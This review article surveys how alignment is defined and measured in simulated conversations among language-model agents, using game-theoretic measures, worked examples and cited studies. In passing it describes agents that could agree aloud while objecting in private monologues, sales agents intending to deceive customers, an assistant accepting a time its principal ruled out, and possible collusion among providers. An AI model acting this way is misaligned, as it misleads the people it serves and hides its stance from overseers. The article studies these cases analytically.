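# Defining and measuring alignment in simulated conversations between AI agents

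## What must be specified before a group of agents can be called aligned

A simulated conversation between AI agents is an experiment in which a computer program passes text among several instances of a language model, each playing a different participant. A language model is a system that continues a text, so it can write a character's next remark when given a description of the character and a record of what others have written. Researchers call each participant an agent, meaning a language model with a prompt (its written instructions), a memory, and a turn to speak or act. They use these conversations to model how opinions spread among people, to test AI assistants that negotiate or work in teams, and to look for failures that do not appear when one model talks to one user.

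Much of this research is about whether the agents are "aligned", a word with several meanings. In AI safety it usually means that a system acts according to human intentions and values. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that researchers on multi-agent systems also use it for a match between the objectives of individual AI models and those of the collective. Psychologists of language use it for speakers who come to use each other's words and phrasing. Agents in the same conversation can therefore be aligned in one sense but not in another. Knowing what goes into a simulation and what comes out helps to make the claim definite.

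### How a conversational simulation works

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so each time an agent speaks, the program that runs the simulation has to send the model the agent's standing instructions, its persona (the identity, role or opinion that the prompt assigns to it), the conversation so far and any news from the simulated world. The model returns the agent's next remark, which the program adds to the record and includes in the text it sends for the next agent. Most of what experimenters call an agent's memory is text that the program sends to the model again with each request.

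*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) describes a fairly typical design. Ten agents share a residential facility for seven simulated days under an authority figure. Each has a fixed name, age, occupation and set of personality traits. A run, or complete simulation, has fifteen turns. Every agent writes one utterance per turn in response to the shared history, for a total of 150. The program inserts the same events at the same points in every run: friction among the residents in the first three turns, coercive intimacy in the fifth, punishment of those who resist in the sixth, and enforced silence in the fourteenth. Nobody steers the agents between these events. The agents keep no memory of earlier runs, so Fukui can treat each run as an independent observation. The program saves the whole conversation as a log.

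Other designs have no plot. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) gives each of ten agents a one-sentence persona, such as "a rural mechanic skeptical of EV practicality and cost", and a starting opinion on subsidies for electric vehicles, expressed as a number from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). The discussion usually lasts twenty rounds. In each round, all the agents read the previous round's statements, write new ones at the same time, and then fill in a questionnaire. This produces two records, the arguments and the answers, which may not match. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the program picks one agent at random, shows it which of two opinions each of the others supports, and asks it to choose one, without any exchange of arguments.

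Designs also differ in who can read what. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by its underlying model, role, tools, connections to other agents and initial tasks. Each agent has its own conversation with the model and learns about another agent's work only through messages or files in a shared folder. A companion paper to Fukui's with the same main title, *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), puts four agents in a closed facility. At every turn, each agent must choose between talking to everyone, whispering to one other agent, and a monologue that only it and the researchers can read. An agent could agree aloud and object in its monologue, and someone would then have to decide which counts.

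Turn order is another choice, and it matters for alignment because an agent that speaks after another may echo the previous speaker, which it cannot do when all agents answer at once. Turn order can also affect planning. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the plan two agents reach may depend on which of them proposes first, even from identical starting conditions. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) presents Concordia, a software library that lets agents act one after another, all at once, or whenever they choose. Concordia borrows the game master from tabletop role-playing games, an additional entity, often run by a language model, that describes the surroundings and determines the result of each action. *Stabilising Generative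 Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses Concordia to restage laboratory experiments as a series of scenes, each of which fixes the place, minor characters and events for one phase.

The prompt can also determine the result before any agent has spoken. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six standards for simulations of social behaviour. One of them, minimal control, says that agents should get the essential context and the available actions but no cue about how to behave. The paper's example of a breach is a study of fake news whose prompts told the agents to "demonstrate confirmation bias". An instruction to work towards consensus would bias a study of agreement in the same way. Personas are a harder case because a persona is itself a cue, and whether it is acceptable depends on the research question. Selfish characters suit a study of how selfish individuals play a public-goods game,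 but they spoil a study of how agents generally play it. A separate standard, on interaction, rules out designs in which a single model merely reads that ten others chose option A.

A simulation leaves behind a transcript and whatever else the program logged, such as questionnaire answers, votes, private monologues and edited files. None of these directly measures what an agent wants. An agent's "preference" may be something the experimenter wrote into the prompt, something the agent answered when asked, or something the experimenter inferred from its choices. Studies vary in which they use, and the three can differ for the same agent.

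### Five questions

A claim about alignment must specify who should be aligned, with what, on which matters, at which level, and when. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) cover much of this in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* when they ask "with whom are agents aligned or misaligned, and on what areas?"

Even when every agent is a copy of one model, a study must specify whether "aligned" describes the individual agents or the group. Srinivasan and colleagues build teams from a model that its developer has already trained to behave well, and test whether the team behaves as well as the model does alone. In Fukui's experiments, alignment is instead a treatment given to individual agents. Some of the ten agents get an extra instruction of about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people, and the other agents cannot tell which ones have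 it. In a study of this kind, "80% aligned agents" means that the experimenter gave such an instruction to 80% of the group.

The target of alignment can be a person's wishes, another agent's goals, an assigned role, the majority's position, a partner's vocabulary or a moral standard. Carichon and colleagues sort a similar range into task objectives, human values and user preferences. Even a target that seems obvious is worth naming, because an agent can match the wrong one very well. Kierans and colleagues give the example of an AI system aligned with an adversary rather than with its developers or owners.

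Their model also divides the world into problem areas, so the same two agents can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another. For example, a landlord's agent and a tenant's agent may agree entirely that the flat needs a new boiler but disagree entirely about who should pay for it. A single alignment score would average the two areas and describe neither accurately.

A claim that agents are aligned must specify whether it applies to one agent, a pair or the whole group, because success at one level does not ensure success at the next. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates individual alignment from collective alignment. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match those of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Collective alignment is how closely the preferences within a group match one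 another. The paper gives the example of two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beach road. If both passengers want an empty motorway, each car can serve its passenger faithfully and the two will still hold each other up.

The term "collective misalignment" specifies that a group is being judged, but its definition varies between papers. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, it means that a group departs from its natural coordination behaviour because its agents interact. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses it for a gap between what agents prefer before they interact and the convention on which the group settles. Neither definition depends on whether the group's behaviour is harmful, so an aligned group could still do something dreadful. Hu and colleagues want a stronger property, which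 they call agreement. It keeps the usual aims of alignment, such as conformity to ethical norms and human intentions, and adds coherent behaviour and mutual understanding across the whole system.

A definition of alignment must also specify when alignment is measured. Carichon and colleagues object to treating alignment as something a system acquires once and then keeps, since agents adapt to one another as they interact. *Alignment Games* (2026), which deals with people and AI systems working together, similarly argues that a system can satisfy a general instruction and still understand an important concept differently from its user, and that the two may have to renegotiate the concept as the task changes. The result can depend on which rounds are measured. For example, an agent whose persona puts it at +0.6 on the subsidy scale might slide to −0.2 by round ten and be back at +0.6 in round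 twenty. Comparing the first and last rounds would show no change, while checking every round would show that the agent spent part of the discussion on the other side.

Once the five questions are answered, a claim of alignment can be specific enough to check, for example that in the last of twenty rounds, each of the ten agents still took the side on electric-vehicle subsidies given in its persona.

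### The notions in use

A notion of alignment is a choice of who should match what. Experiments on simulated conversations use at least seven.

- Fit with a principal: the agent pursues what the person or organisation it acts for would prefer.
- Compatible goals: the agents can all get what they are after without getting in one another's way. Their goals need not be the same.
- Fidelity to a persona: the stance that an agent expresses tracks the stance that its prompt assigned, which is how Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues define alignment.
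- Agreement: the agents arrive at the same position or decision, whatever its merits.
- Shared language and beliefs: the agents use the same expressions for the same things and have the same picture of the situation. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (2025) summarises a model by Pickering and Garrod in which speakers align in words, sentence structure and meaning, and *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) adds that people make some of these arrangements with one particular partner only.
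- Acting on human values: what the agents do meets a standard that people hold, such as not harming bystanders, whether or not any principal asked for it.
- Good outcomes for the group: the people for whom the agents act come out well, taken together. As Sourbut and colleagues stress, this depends on capability as well as on matching preferences, since agents with the right aims can still bungle the job.

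A short conversation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose one assistant acts for Mara, who has told it that she cannot meet before ten, and another acts for Joel, who would like to meet at eight. Joel's assistant proposes eight, and Mara's assistant replies that eight is perfect. The pair is fully aligned by the standard of agreement, but Mara's assistant has failed by the standard of fit with a principal, because it accepted a time she had ruled out. If it had held out for ten and the conversation had ended without a meeting time, it would have passed on fit and the pair would have failed on agreement. And if its prompt had also described it as an easy-going colleague who hates friction, accepting eight at once would count as fidelity to its persona.

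All of these verdicts are correct, but only the agreement is visible in the transcript. Mara's constraint is in the prompt, so someone who read only the conversation could not notice the failure.

### From a broad idea to a score

Once a notion of alignment has been chosen, it still has to be turned into a measurement. Political scientists have long had this problem with words like "democracy", and *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides the process into four levels. The background concept is everything that people mean by the word. The systematised concept is the specific formulation that one researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results. Errors can occur at every level. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on why evaluating generative AI is a problem for social science,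 applies the scheme to AI systems and calls the indicators measurement instruments.

Adcock and Collier warn against two opposite habits in defining a broad idea. Some researchers treat a word as if it could mean anything, which leads others to misunderstand or dismiss their work. A study that called agents aligned because their replies had similar lengths would deserve to be dismissed. Other researchers insist that the word has one real meaning, which excludes all others. Adcock and Collier advise researchers to argue for a definition from the goals of their research, not from what the word "really" means.

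A definition of alignment has to say which observable things count and how they combine, and one sentence is rarely enough for that. For example, "The agent keeps to its persona" doesn't specify how to classify an agent whose stance goes from +0.6 to +0.1, which has lost most of its conviction but is still on the same side. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues deal with this by treating how far the stance moved and whether it changed sign as separate questions.

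The instrument might be a questionnaire, a list of keywords, a group of human annotators, or a judge model, which is a language model that scores what other models wrote. Instruments typically go wrong by picking up a related property. For example, a count of the phrase "I agree" will pick up courtesy. The questionnaire on electric vehicles guards against one such error. The agent rates six statements from 1 to 7, three favouring subsidies and three opposing them, and the program reverses the ratings of the opposing statements before combining the answers. An agent that answers 7 to everything therefore scores 0, whereas a questionnaire with only favourable statements would have recorded it as strongly supporting subsidies.

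Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a measurement instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, which rely on crowdworkers but never specify how stereotyping appears in a text. The workers therefore have to use their own, possibly contradictory, understandings. The same problem arises if an experimenter gives a judge model a transcript and asks it to rate how aligned the agents are on a scale from 1 to 10. If the judge gives the exchange about Mara's meeting a 7, nobody can tell which of the seven notions of alignment the score refers to.

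A sound instrument can still give a misleading score if the researcher applies it to the wrong cases or summarises the results badly. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) argues that a measurement has to specify the amount, the instances and the population as carefully as the concept. For example, anyone who uses the outputs of deliberate attacks on a search system to estimate how often it stereotypes in ordinary use will vastly overestimate the problem. Likewise, a scenario that escalates to coercion and punishment shows how agents respond to that kind of pressure, but provides little evidence of how they would behave in an ordinary planning meeting. The amount needs to be specified because different results can have the same average. The mean shift is 0.1 if all ten agents move by 0.1, but also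 if one moves by 1.0 and the other nine do not move, and a researcher interested in defectors would want to know which of these happened.

Researchers can also work through the steps backwards, from an odd score to the instrument or the definition. Adcock and Collier imagine someone who doubts whether Mexico before 2000 should score 5 out of 10 for democracy. That person may think that the indicator fails to capture the definition, or that the definition leaves out part of what democracy is. Adcock and Collier count only the doubt about the indicator as a question of measurement validity, which AI researchers often call construct validity. In a study of agents, one critic might object that the questionnaire scored a sarcastic answer as sincere, and another that agents who unanimously adopt a cruel plan should not count as aligned. A better questionnaire would fix the first problem, but settling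 the second requires an argument about which notion of alignment the study should have used.

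## Measuring whether goals match: agents, their principals and each other

One notion of alignment is whether an agent pursues what its principal would prefer, and another is whether several agents' goals are compatible. Both have formal measures, mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The game-theoretic measures require numbers for how much each participant wants each outcome. Experimenters have some of these numbers if they write the payoffs into a simulation, but not if they have only a transcript, so the measures have limited use for free conversation.

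### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues model delegation as two games played with the same moves. Each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. The agents' game lists each agent's payoff for every combination of moves, and the principals' game lists each principal's payoff. A payoff, or utility, is a number for how strongly a player prefers an outcome. An AI agent's payoffs describe the choices it tends to make and imply nothing about whether it has feelings.

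Mara rides in one of the paper's two self-driving cars and Joel in the other. A car gets 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beach road. If both cars take the same road, congestion reduces what each gets by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The passengers have their own preferences, and Mara likes the sea. The table always lists Mara or her car first.

| Routes taken | Payoffs to the cars | Cars' average | Payoffs to the passengers | Passengers' average |
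|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both motorway | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Mara motorway, Joel beach | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Mara beach, Joel motorway | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Both beach | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

The motorway is the dominant choice for each car, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other car does. A car gets 3 instead of 2 by taking the motorway if the other car is on the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if the other car is on the beach road. Both cars therefore take the motorway. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

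Sourbut and colleagues define welfare as the average payoff, and welfare regret as the gap between the best available welfare and the welfare obtained. The cars get 3 out of a possible 4, so their regret is 1. The passengers get 2.5 out of a possible 5, so their regret is 2.5. The model is meant to explain the principals' regret.

### Measuring alignment

Raw payoffs are not comparable, because different numbers can represent the same preferences. If someone doubled all of Mara's payoffs and added seven, she would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles. Sourbut and colleagues therefore normalise each player's payoffs before comparing them:

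normalised payoff = (payoff − c) / m

Here c is a central value, such as the player's mean payoff, and m is the overall size of the payoffs after c is subtracted from each. Mara's car has payoffs of 3, 6, 2 and 0, with a mean of 2.75. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75. Their Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 4.33, and dividing by it gives 0.06, 0.75, −0.17 and −0.64. Any other way of writing the same preferences gives the same four numbers.

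Individual alignment compares an agent with its principal:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between their normalised payoffs)

The score is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have exactly opposite ones. With mean-centring and the Euclidean norm, Joel's car scores 0.90 and Mara's car scores 0.24. Mara's car scores low because she would most like to take the beach road while Joel takes the motorway, but her car would much rather have the motorway to itself.

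Scores between 0 and 1 are easy to misread. With these choices of c and m, the score equals 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the agent's payoffs and the principal's. An agent whose preferences are uncorrelated with its principal's (ρ = 0) therefore scores 0.29, which looks like modest alignment. A score of 0.9 requires a correlation of 0.98.

Collective alignment compares the agents with one another. The calculation imagines an agent that cares only about the group's welfare and takes the distance of each real agent from it:

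collective alignment = 1 − weighted average of (distance between agent i's normalised payoffs and μ)

The imaginary agent's payoffs, μ, are the sum of the agents' centred payoffs divided by the sum of their sizes m. The same sizes serve as weights, so an agent with stronger preferences counts for more. The two cars have equal sizes, so μ is the average of their normalised payoffs: 0.06, 0.29, 0.29 and −0.64. Each car differs from μ by 0.46 on the two outcomes where the cars split up, and matches it on the other two. The distance is √(0.46² + 0.46²) = 0.65, and collective alignment is about 0.35. The correlation between the cars' payoffs is only 0.15, so this score too is close to what unrelated preferences would give.

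A different norm gives somewhat different numbers. In an appendix, Sourbut and colleagues work the same example with the maximum norm, which counts only the largest difference, and get a collective alignment of 1/3. They chose it because it keeps the arithmetic simple, but warn that it can give the worst possible score to preferences that are not opposite, which they want a norm to avoid. Under this norm, for example, a player with normalised payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 is as far from one with 1, 1 and −1 as from its true opposite, 1, 0 and −1. Alignment scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same norm.

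### Measuring capability

Individual capability measures how well an agent does by its own preferences, given what the others do:

individual capability = (payoff obtained − worst available) / (best available − worst available)

When both cars take the motorway, each gets 3 when it could have got either 3 or 2, so each has a capability of 1. The measure applies equally to agents with terrible goals.

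Collective capability measures how far the agents do better together than their separate incentives would lead them to. If every agent is individually perfect, it is:

collective capability = (welfare obtained − welfare in the worst equilibrium) / (best welfare − welfare in the worst equilibrium)

The cars score (3 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 0 if both take the motorway, and 1 if they agree to split up. If the agents also make individual mistakes, the starting point drops to the worst result consistent with mistakes of that size. Sourbut and colleagues don't specify how agents achieve the improvement, which could come through promises, norms, institutions or talk. Researchers who simulate conversations are usually interested in the talk.

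They also proved that the four measures are independent. Whatever values three of them take, the fourth can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game, so a high score on one is no evidence about the others.

### How perfect control can end badly

Suppose now that Mara's and Joel's goals exactly match those of their cars. Each car then scores 1 on both individual alignment and individual capability, which means that every principal has perfect control of their agent. Both cars still take the motorway, and the passengers get 3 when 4 was available. Nothing is wrong with either car, and retraining one to serve its passenger better could not help.

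The loss can be far larger. Sourbut and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Suppose each player gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Perfectly controlled agents both defect, and their principals lose 0.98 out of a possible 1. The loss approaches 1 as the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection move closer to 1 and 0.

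Similar goals among the agents don't prevent this either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a figure, say from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower figure, except that whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The players' interests hardly differ, and collective alignment is above 0.9. But a player always does better by going just below the other's figure, so in the only equilibrium both name 2, though they could have had 100 each. As the number of possible figures grows, collective alignment and the proportion of welfare lost both approach 1.

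The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' regret. With hats marking the principals' quantities and n the number of principals, it is:

ŵ* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The left side is the principals' regret. On the right, the sum is the contribution of individual misalignment (IA is individual alignment), weighted towards principals with stronger preferences. K is a constant that depends on the norm. In the brackets, w₀ − w_ε is the welfare that the agents may lose through individual mistakes, and the other term is the welfare they lose by failing to cooperate (CC is collective capability, and w* is the best welfare available to the agents). The factor r* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs. For the perfectly controlled cars, every term on the right is zero except the loss from failing to cooperate, which is 4 −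 3 = 1 and exactly equals the regret.

The last term, R, covers a problem that Sourbut and colleagues call calibration. Suppose Joel is on his way to hospital, and every difference between the outcomes matters ten times as much to him as his car's payoffs indicate. Multiplying by ten does not change the normalised payoffs, so his car is still perfectly aligned with him. The cars cooperate perfectly and split up, but they have no reason to prefer one way of splitting to the other, since both give them an average of 4. The passengers' average is 31 if Joel gets the motorway and 13 if Mara does. Perfect scores on individual alignment and on both kinds of capability therefore guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. To guarantee the highest welfare, the agents' payoffs must also be in the same proportion to one another as the principals' payoffs.

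Collective alignment mainly affects how good the best available outcome can be. If each car could have the motorway to itself, their average would be 6, which the paper calls the ideal welfare. The best achievable average is 4. A separate theorem shows that the gap between the two is at most (K Σmᵢ/n)(1 − collective alignment). For the cars, this limit is 4.33 × 0.65, or about 2.8, and the actual gap is 2.

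These are limits on how bad things can get, not predictions. Badly aligned agents may still do well for their principals by luck, or because something outside the model restrains them. The mistakes term can also be surprisingly large, because in some games exact equilibrium play gives everyone the ideal outcome but slightly imperfect play can end near the worst one.

### Random games, and what can be inferred from observation

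Sourbut and colleagues tested these relationships on randomly generated payoff tables, without language models. They varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each and averaged the principals' welfare over all the outcomes consistent with the four measures. Welfare rose with every measure. Individual alignment had more effect than the capabilities, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Collective alignment capped the principals' welfare when everything else was nearly perfect.

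The pattern held when the other measures were fixed at values from 0 to 1 and the games had up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser in larger games and at lower values. The experiments support the mathematics, but they are weak evidence about which failure matters most in practice. Randomly drawn payoffs are not much like those of a negotiation, and fixing individual alignment at 0.9 assumes that agents' preferences correlate at 0.98 with their principals'.

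They also tested how well an observer could estimate the measures from a limited sample of outcomes and payoffs, using 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to infer than capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing the agent's and principal's payoffs across the sampled outcomes. Estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved instead, and competent agents may never produce the worse outcomes needed for comparison.

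Agents' behaviour is also harder to interpret when they are observed only in a group. If Joel's car takes the beach road while Mara's takes the motorway, Joel's might be giving way as part of an agreement, or it might be unable to work out the better route. Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that the observer sees the agents act both alone and together, and that no payoff is negative. Even then, their method gives only upper limits on the two capabilities.

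The observer in these tests received the true payoffs of every sampled outcome, for both agents and principals, so the results don't show that alignment is easy to infer from a conversation. When the agents are language models, finding those payoffs takes most of the effort.

### The chance that two agents are in conflict

Kierans and colleagues use a misalignment score that requires less information. For a given problem area, the score is the probability that two different agents, drawn at random from the population, hold incompatible goals. The population can include humans as well as AI agents. They adapted the score from a model of controversy among people.

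If ten agents are planning an event and five want it in Rome, three in Oslo and two online, then 31 of the 45 pairs of agents disagree (5×3 + 5×2 + 3×2), so misalignment is 31/45, or 0.69.

Goals can also conflict partially. Each pair of goals has a conflict level from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive), and each agent has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about the area. The contribution of a pair of agents is the conflict level times the geometric mean of their weights:

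misalignment = Σ over pairs (conflict × √(w₁ × w₂)) / number of pairs

If the Rome and Oslo groups would happily alternate between the two cities, their conflict level might be 0.2. Their fifteen pairs would then count as three, and the score would fall to 19/45, or 0.42. If instead all goals exclude one another but the two agents who want an online event care little about it, with weights of 0.25 against 1 for everyone else, each conflicting pair that includes one of them counts half and the score is 23/45, or 0.51. An agent with no goal in the area doesn't conflict with any other agent.

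Kierans and colleagues average the scores when there are several problem areas. In one example, a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system score 0.09 for groceries, where all three benefit from a quick order. They score 0.42 for household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse buying and the system wants a larger basket. The overall score is 0.26. The researchers chose the conflict levels and weights behind these figures by hand, so the figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements of a real shop.

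Averaging can also hide a serious conflict among trivial ones. In another example, self-driving vehicles and pedestrians have fully conflicting goals in eight areas, from collisions to appropriate speed. With equal numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, collisions with pedestrians score 0.35 on their own, but the average over all eight areas is about 0.11 because the pedestrians hardly care about most of the other areas.

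The paper describes the score as running from 0 up to, but not including, (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of goals. With three goals that would be 0.67, yet the ten event planners score 0.69. The stated ceiling applies only to large groups. For n agents divided equally among k mutually exclusive goals, the paper's appendix gives the exact maximum:

maximum misalignment = n(k − 1) / (k(n − 1))

Two opposed agents have a misalignment score of 1, since the only possible pair is in conflict. Ten agents split five against five score 0.56, and a very large group split in half scores just over 0.5. The drop from 1 to 0.56 doesn't mean that the larger group gets along better, because both groups are split evenly between two camps. Scores from groups of different sizes are comparable only after each is divided by the maximum possible score for a group of that size.

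A low score can be misleading too. If ten sales agents all intend to deceive their customers, no two of them conflict and the score is 0. Adding five customers who object means that 50 of the 105 pairs conflict and the score is 0.48, while adding only one gives 0.18. The score therefore depends on who is included in the population, which the formula does not determine. Kierans and colleagues also leave out differences in power, so an agent that controls the budget counts the same as one that takes notes.

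Goals also need careful wording, because two agents with the same goal have a conflict level of 0 by construction. If both cars in the delegation game are described as wanting "the motorway to myself", they count as perfectly aligned. The measure shows their conflict only if the experimenter writes the goals as states of the world, with Mara's car alone on the motorway as one goal and Joel's car alone on it as the other.

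### The debate over two-player games

AI safety researchers have also debated online how to score alignment in a simple two-player game. Most agree that the players' incentives are perfectly aligned if they always receive the same payoff, and completely opposed if one player's gain is always the other's loss. It is harder to decide how to score games that fall between these extremes.

The obvious measure is the correlation between the players' payoffs, which is +1 at one extreme and −1 at the other. Critics objected that it gives both players the same score even if one always cooperates and the other always exploits this. It also gives equal weight to every cell of the payoff table, including outcomes that both players would avoid. Another proposal compares the highest total the players can reach with the total if each got its favourite outcome. For the cars, these totals are 8 and 12. Its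 proposers noted that a single extremely good but implausible outcome, such as winning the lottery, could change the score drastically.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed scoring what a player actually does. Hold player A's choice fixed, and look at how well B's choice serves A:

alignment of B with A = (A's payoff − the lowest B could have given A) / (the highest B could have given A − the lowest)

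When Mara's car takes the motorway, its payoff is 3 if Joel's car joins it and 6 if Joel's car takes the beach road. Joel's car takes the motorway too, so it scores 0 towards Mara's car, and Mara's car scores 0 towards Joel's for the same reason. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that cooperates scores 1 towards its partner even if the partner defects and scores 0. The formula doesn't use B's own payoffs, so B can score 1 in a game of pure conflict by deliberately letting A win.

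One participant objected that Kosoy's formula rates an action, while the original question was about incentives. The objection seems right, because a single choice can help someone by accident, and people who call an AI system aligned usually mean that it would act well in many different situations. But the formula can also be applied to incentives if we assume that B chooses whatever is best for itself. The score then shows how B's self-interest affects A.

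A score for actions has practical advantages for simulations. The same formula can rate how well an agent serves its principal. When both cars take the motorway, Mara gets 2 and would have got 4 if her car had chosen the beach road, so her car scores 0. Joel gets 3 whichever road his car takes, so his car had no opportunity to help or harm him and its score is undefined. An experimenter needs only the principal's payoffs and a set of alternative actions, which they could get by restarting the conversation at the same turn and letting the agent reply differently.

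Participants also disagreed about what the numbers in a payoff table represent. Game theorists usually treat them as utilities, so if a player regularly acts against them, the table has the wrong numbers for that player. The numbers can also be read as amounts of money or points, which an altruistic player may want the other side to have. Language-model agents raise this problem because a prompt can promise an agent six points for the motorway, but the agent's choices may not follow the points.

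### When misaligned agents serve a user well

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved that under certain conditions, a user surrounded by misaligned agents can do almost as well as a user with a perfectly aligned agent.

Their user has to choose an action without knowing a fact that determines which action is best, and consults several AI advisers that have relevant information. In one of their examples, a doctor consults medical models financed by drug companies. Each model's goals include both good treatment and getting the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. Suppose that drug X is worth 0.6 to the doctor and drug Y 0.5. The model financed by X's maker assigns them values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the one financed by Y's maker assigns them 0.4 and 0.7. Neither model is well aligned with the doctor, but their biases cancel out, so the averages of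 their values are exactly the doctor's 0.6 and 0.5.

Collina and colleagues call the general condition approximate market alignment. It holds if there are non-negative weights and a constant such that the weighted average of the advisers' utilities, plus the constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. Nobody has to know the weights.

Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, a fixed policy for how its model replies, much as a company does when it releases a model. The user knows these rules, talks to all the advisers in the way that suits her best, and then acts. The theorem states that in a Nash equilibrium among the providers, where none of them could gain by changing its rule alone, the user's expected utility is at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would have given her, minus 2ε.

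To prove this, suppose one provider switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user could then ignore the other providers and get at least the aligned-adviser utility. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. If the switch has the same effect whoever makes it, the sum of the providers' gains and losses, weighted by the market-alignment weights, cannot be positive. This sum is within 2ε of the change in the user's own utility, so she cannot gain more than 2ε from the switch. Her equilibrium utility is therefore at most 2ε below the aligned-adviser utility.

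The step about who makes the switch also assumes that an aligned adviser could tell the user enough to identify her best action. She would then take that action regardless of who informed her. Collina and colleagues have two variants with weaker requirements. In one, the user reports her beliefs honestly and chooses with some randomness, and in the other, she tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one.

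They also tested how often the market-alignment condition might hold. A language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, and up to 100 versions of the model with reworded prompts stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted blend of the AIs matched the simulated human substantially better than any single AI did. The same happened with average film ratings and with people's answers to opinion polls. The best blend can never be worse than the best individual AI, because putting all the weight on one AI also counts as a blend, so the informative result is the size of the improvement. In simulations of the variant with a single chosen adviser, the user's results were always at least as good as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

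This result is compatible with the limits on regret in delegation games, because those limits describe how much harm misalignment allows, and competition can prevent that harm. The situations also differ, since the user makes the final choice herself and can compare advisers, while Mara and Joel each depend on one car. The guarantee has gaps that matter for simulations. It only covers one provider changing its policy at a time, so it doesn't rule out collusion. And if every sponsor profits from expensive drugs, no average of their models will remove that shared bias.

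### What an experimenter must know about utilities

Applying these measures to a free conversation requires a list of possible outcomes, and the choice of list can determine the result. Suppose Mara and Joel could meet at eight o'clock, meet at ten o'clock or not meet. Mara values these outcomes at 0, 10 and 4, and Joel at 10, 4 and 0. With mean-centring and the Euclidean norm, the collective alignment of two agents with these preferences is 0.13. Adding a meeting at three in the morning, which both value at −20, raises collective alignment to 0.73, although nobody would have proposed it. Researchers should therefore fix the list of outcomes before the simulation starts and report it with the score.

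The experimenter also needs each player's utility for every outcome on the list, including those the conversation never reached. A prompt such as "Mara prefers ten o'clock" at most ranks the outcomes. The experimenter can turn a ranking into numbers by asking about gambles. If Mara is indifferent between having no meeting and a gamble with a 40% chance of meeting at ten and a 60% chance of meeting at eight, then having no meeting is worth 4 on a scale where eight is 0 and ten is 10. The experimenter can ask an agent the same questions, but its answers may not match what it does in the conversation.

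Individual alignment needs no comparison between people, since normalising removes differences of scale. For collective alignment and welfare, someone has to decide whether Mara's 10 counts for as much as Joel's 10, and observation can't settle that. The two capabilities also require knowing what the agents could have achieved by acting differently, which in practice means running the simulation again with other choices.

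A workable compromise is to let the agents talk freely but require them to end by choosing from a fixed list of options, for which the experimenter has already written down the principals' payoffs. The experimenter can then calculate the principals' welfare regret from the decision, even without knowing the agents' own utilities. If the assistants settle on eight o'clock, Mara and Joel get an average payoff of 5 instead of the 7 they would have got at ten o'clock, so the regret is 2. The experimenter cannot tell from the regret alone whether Mara's assistant had the wrong goal, negotiated badly, or gave in because Joel's refused to concede. To find out, the experimenter would need to know what each assistant was trying to achieve and what it would have done with a different partner.

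## Measuring whether agents keep to an assigned role or opinion

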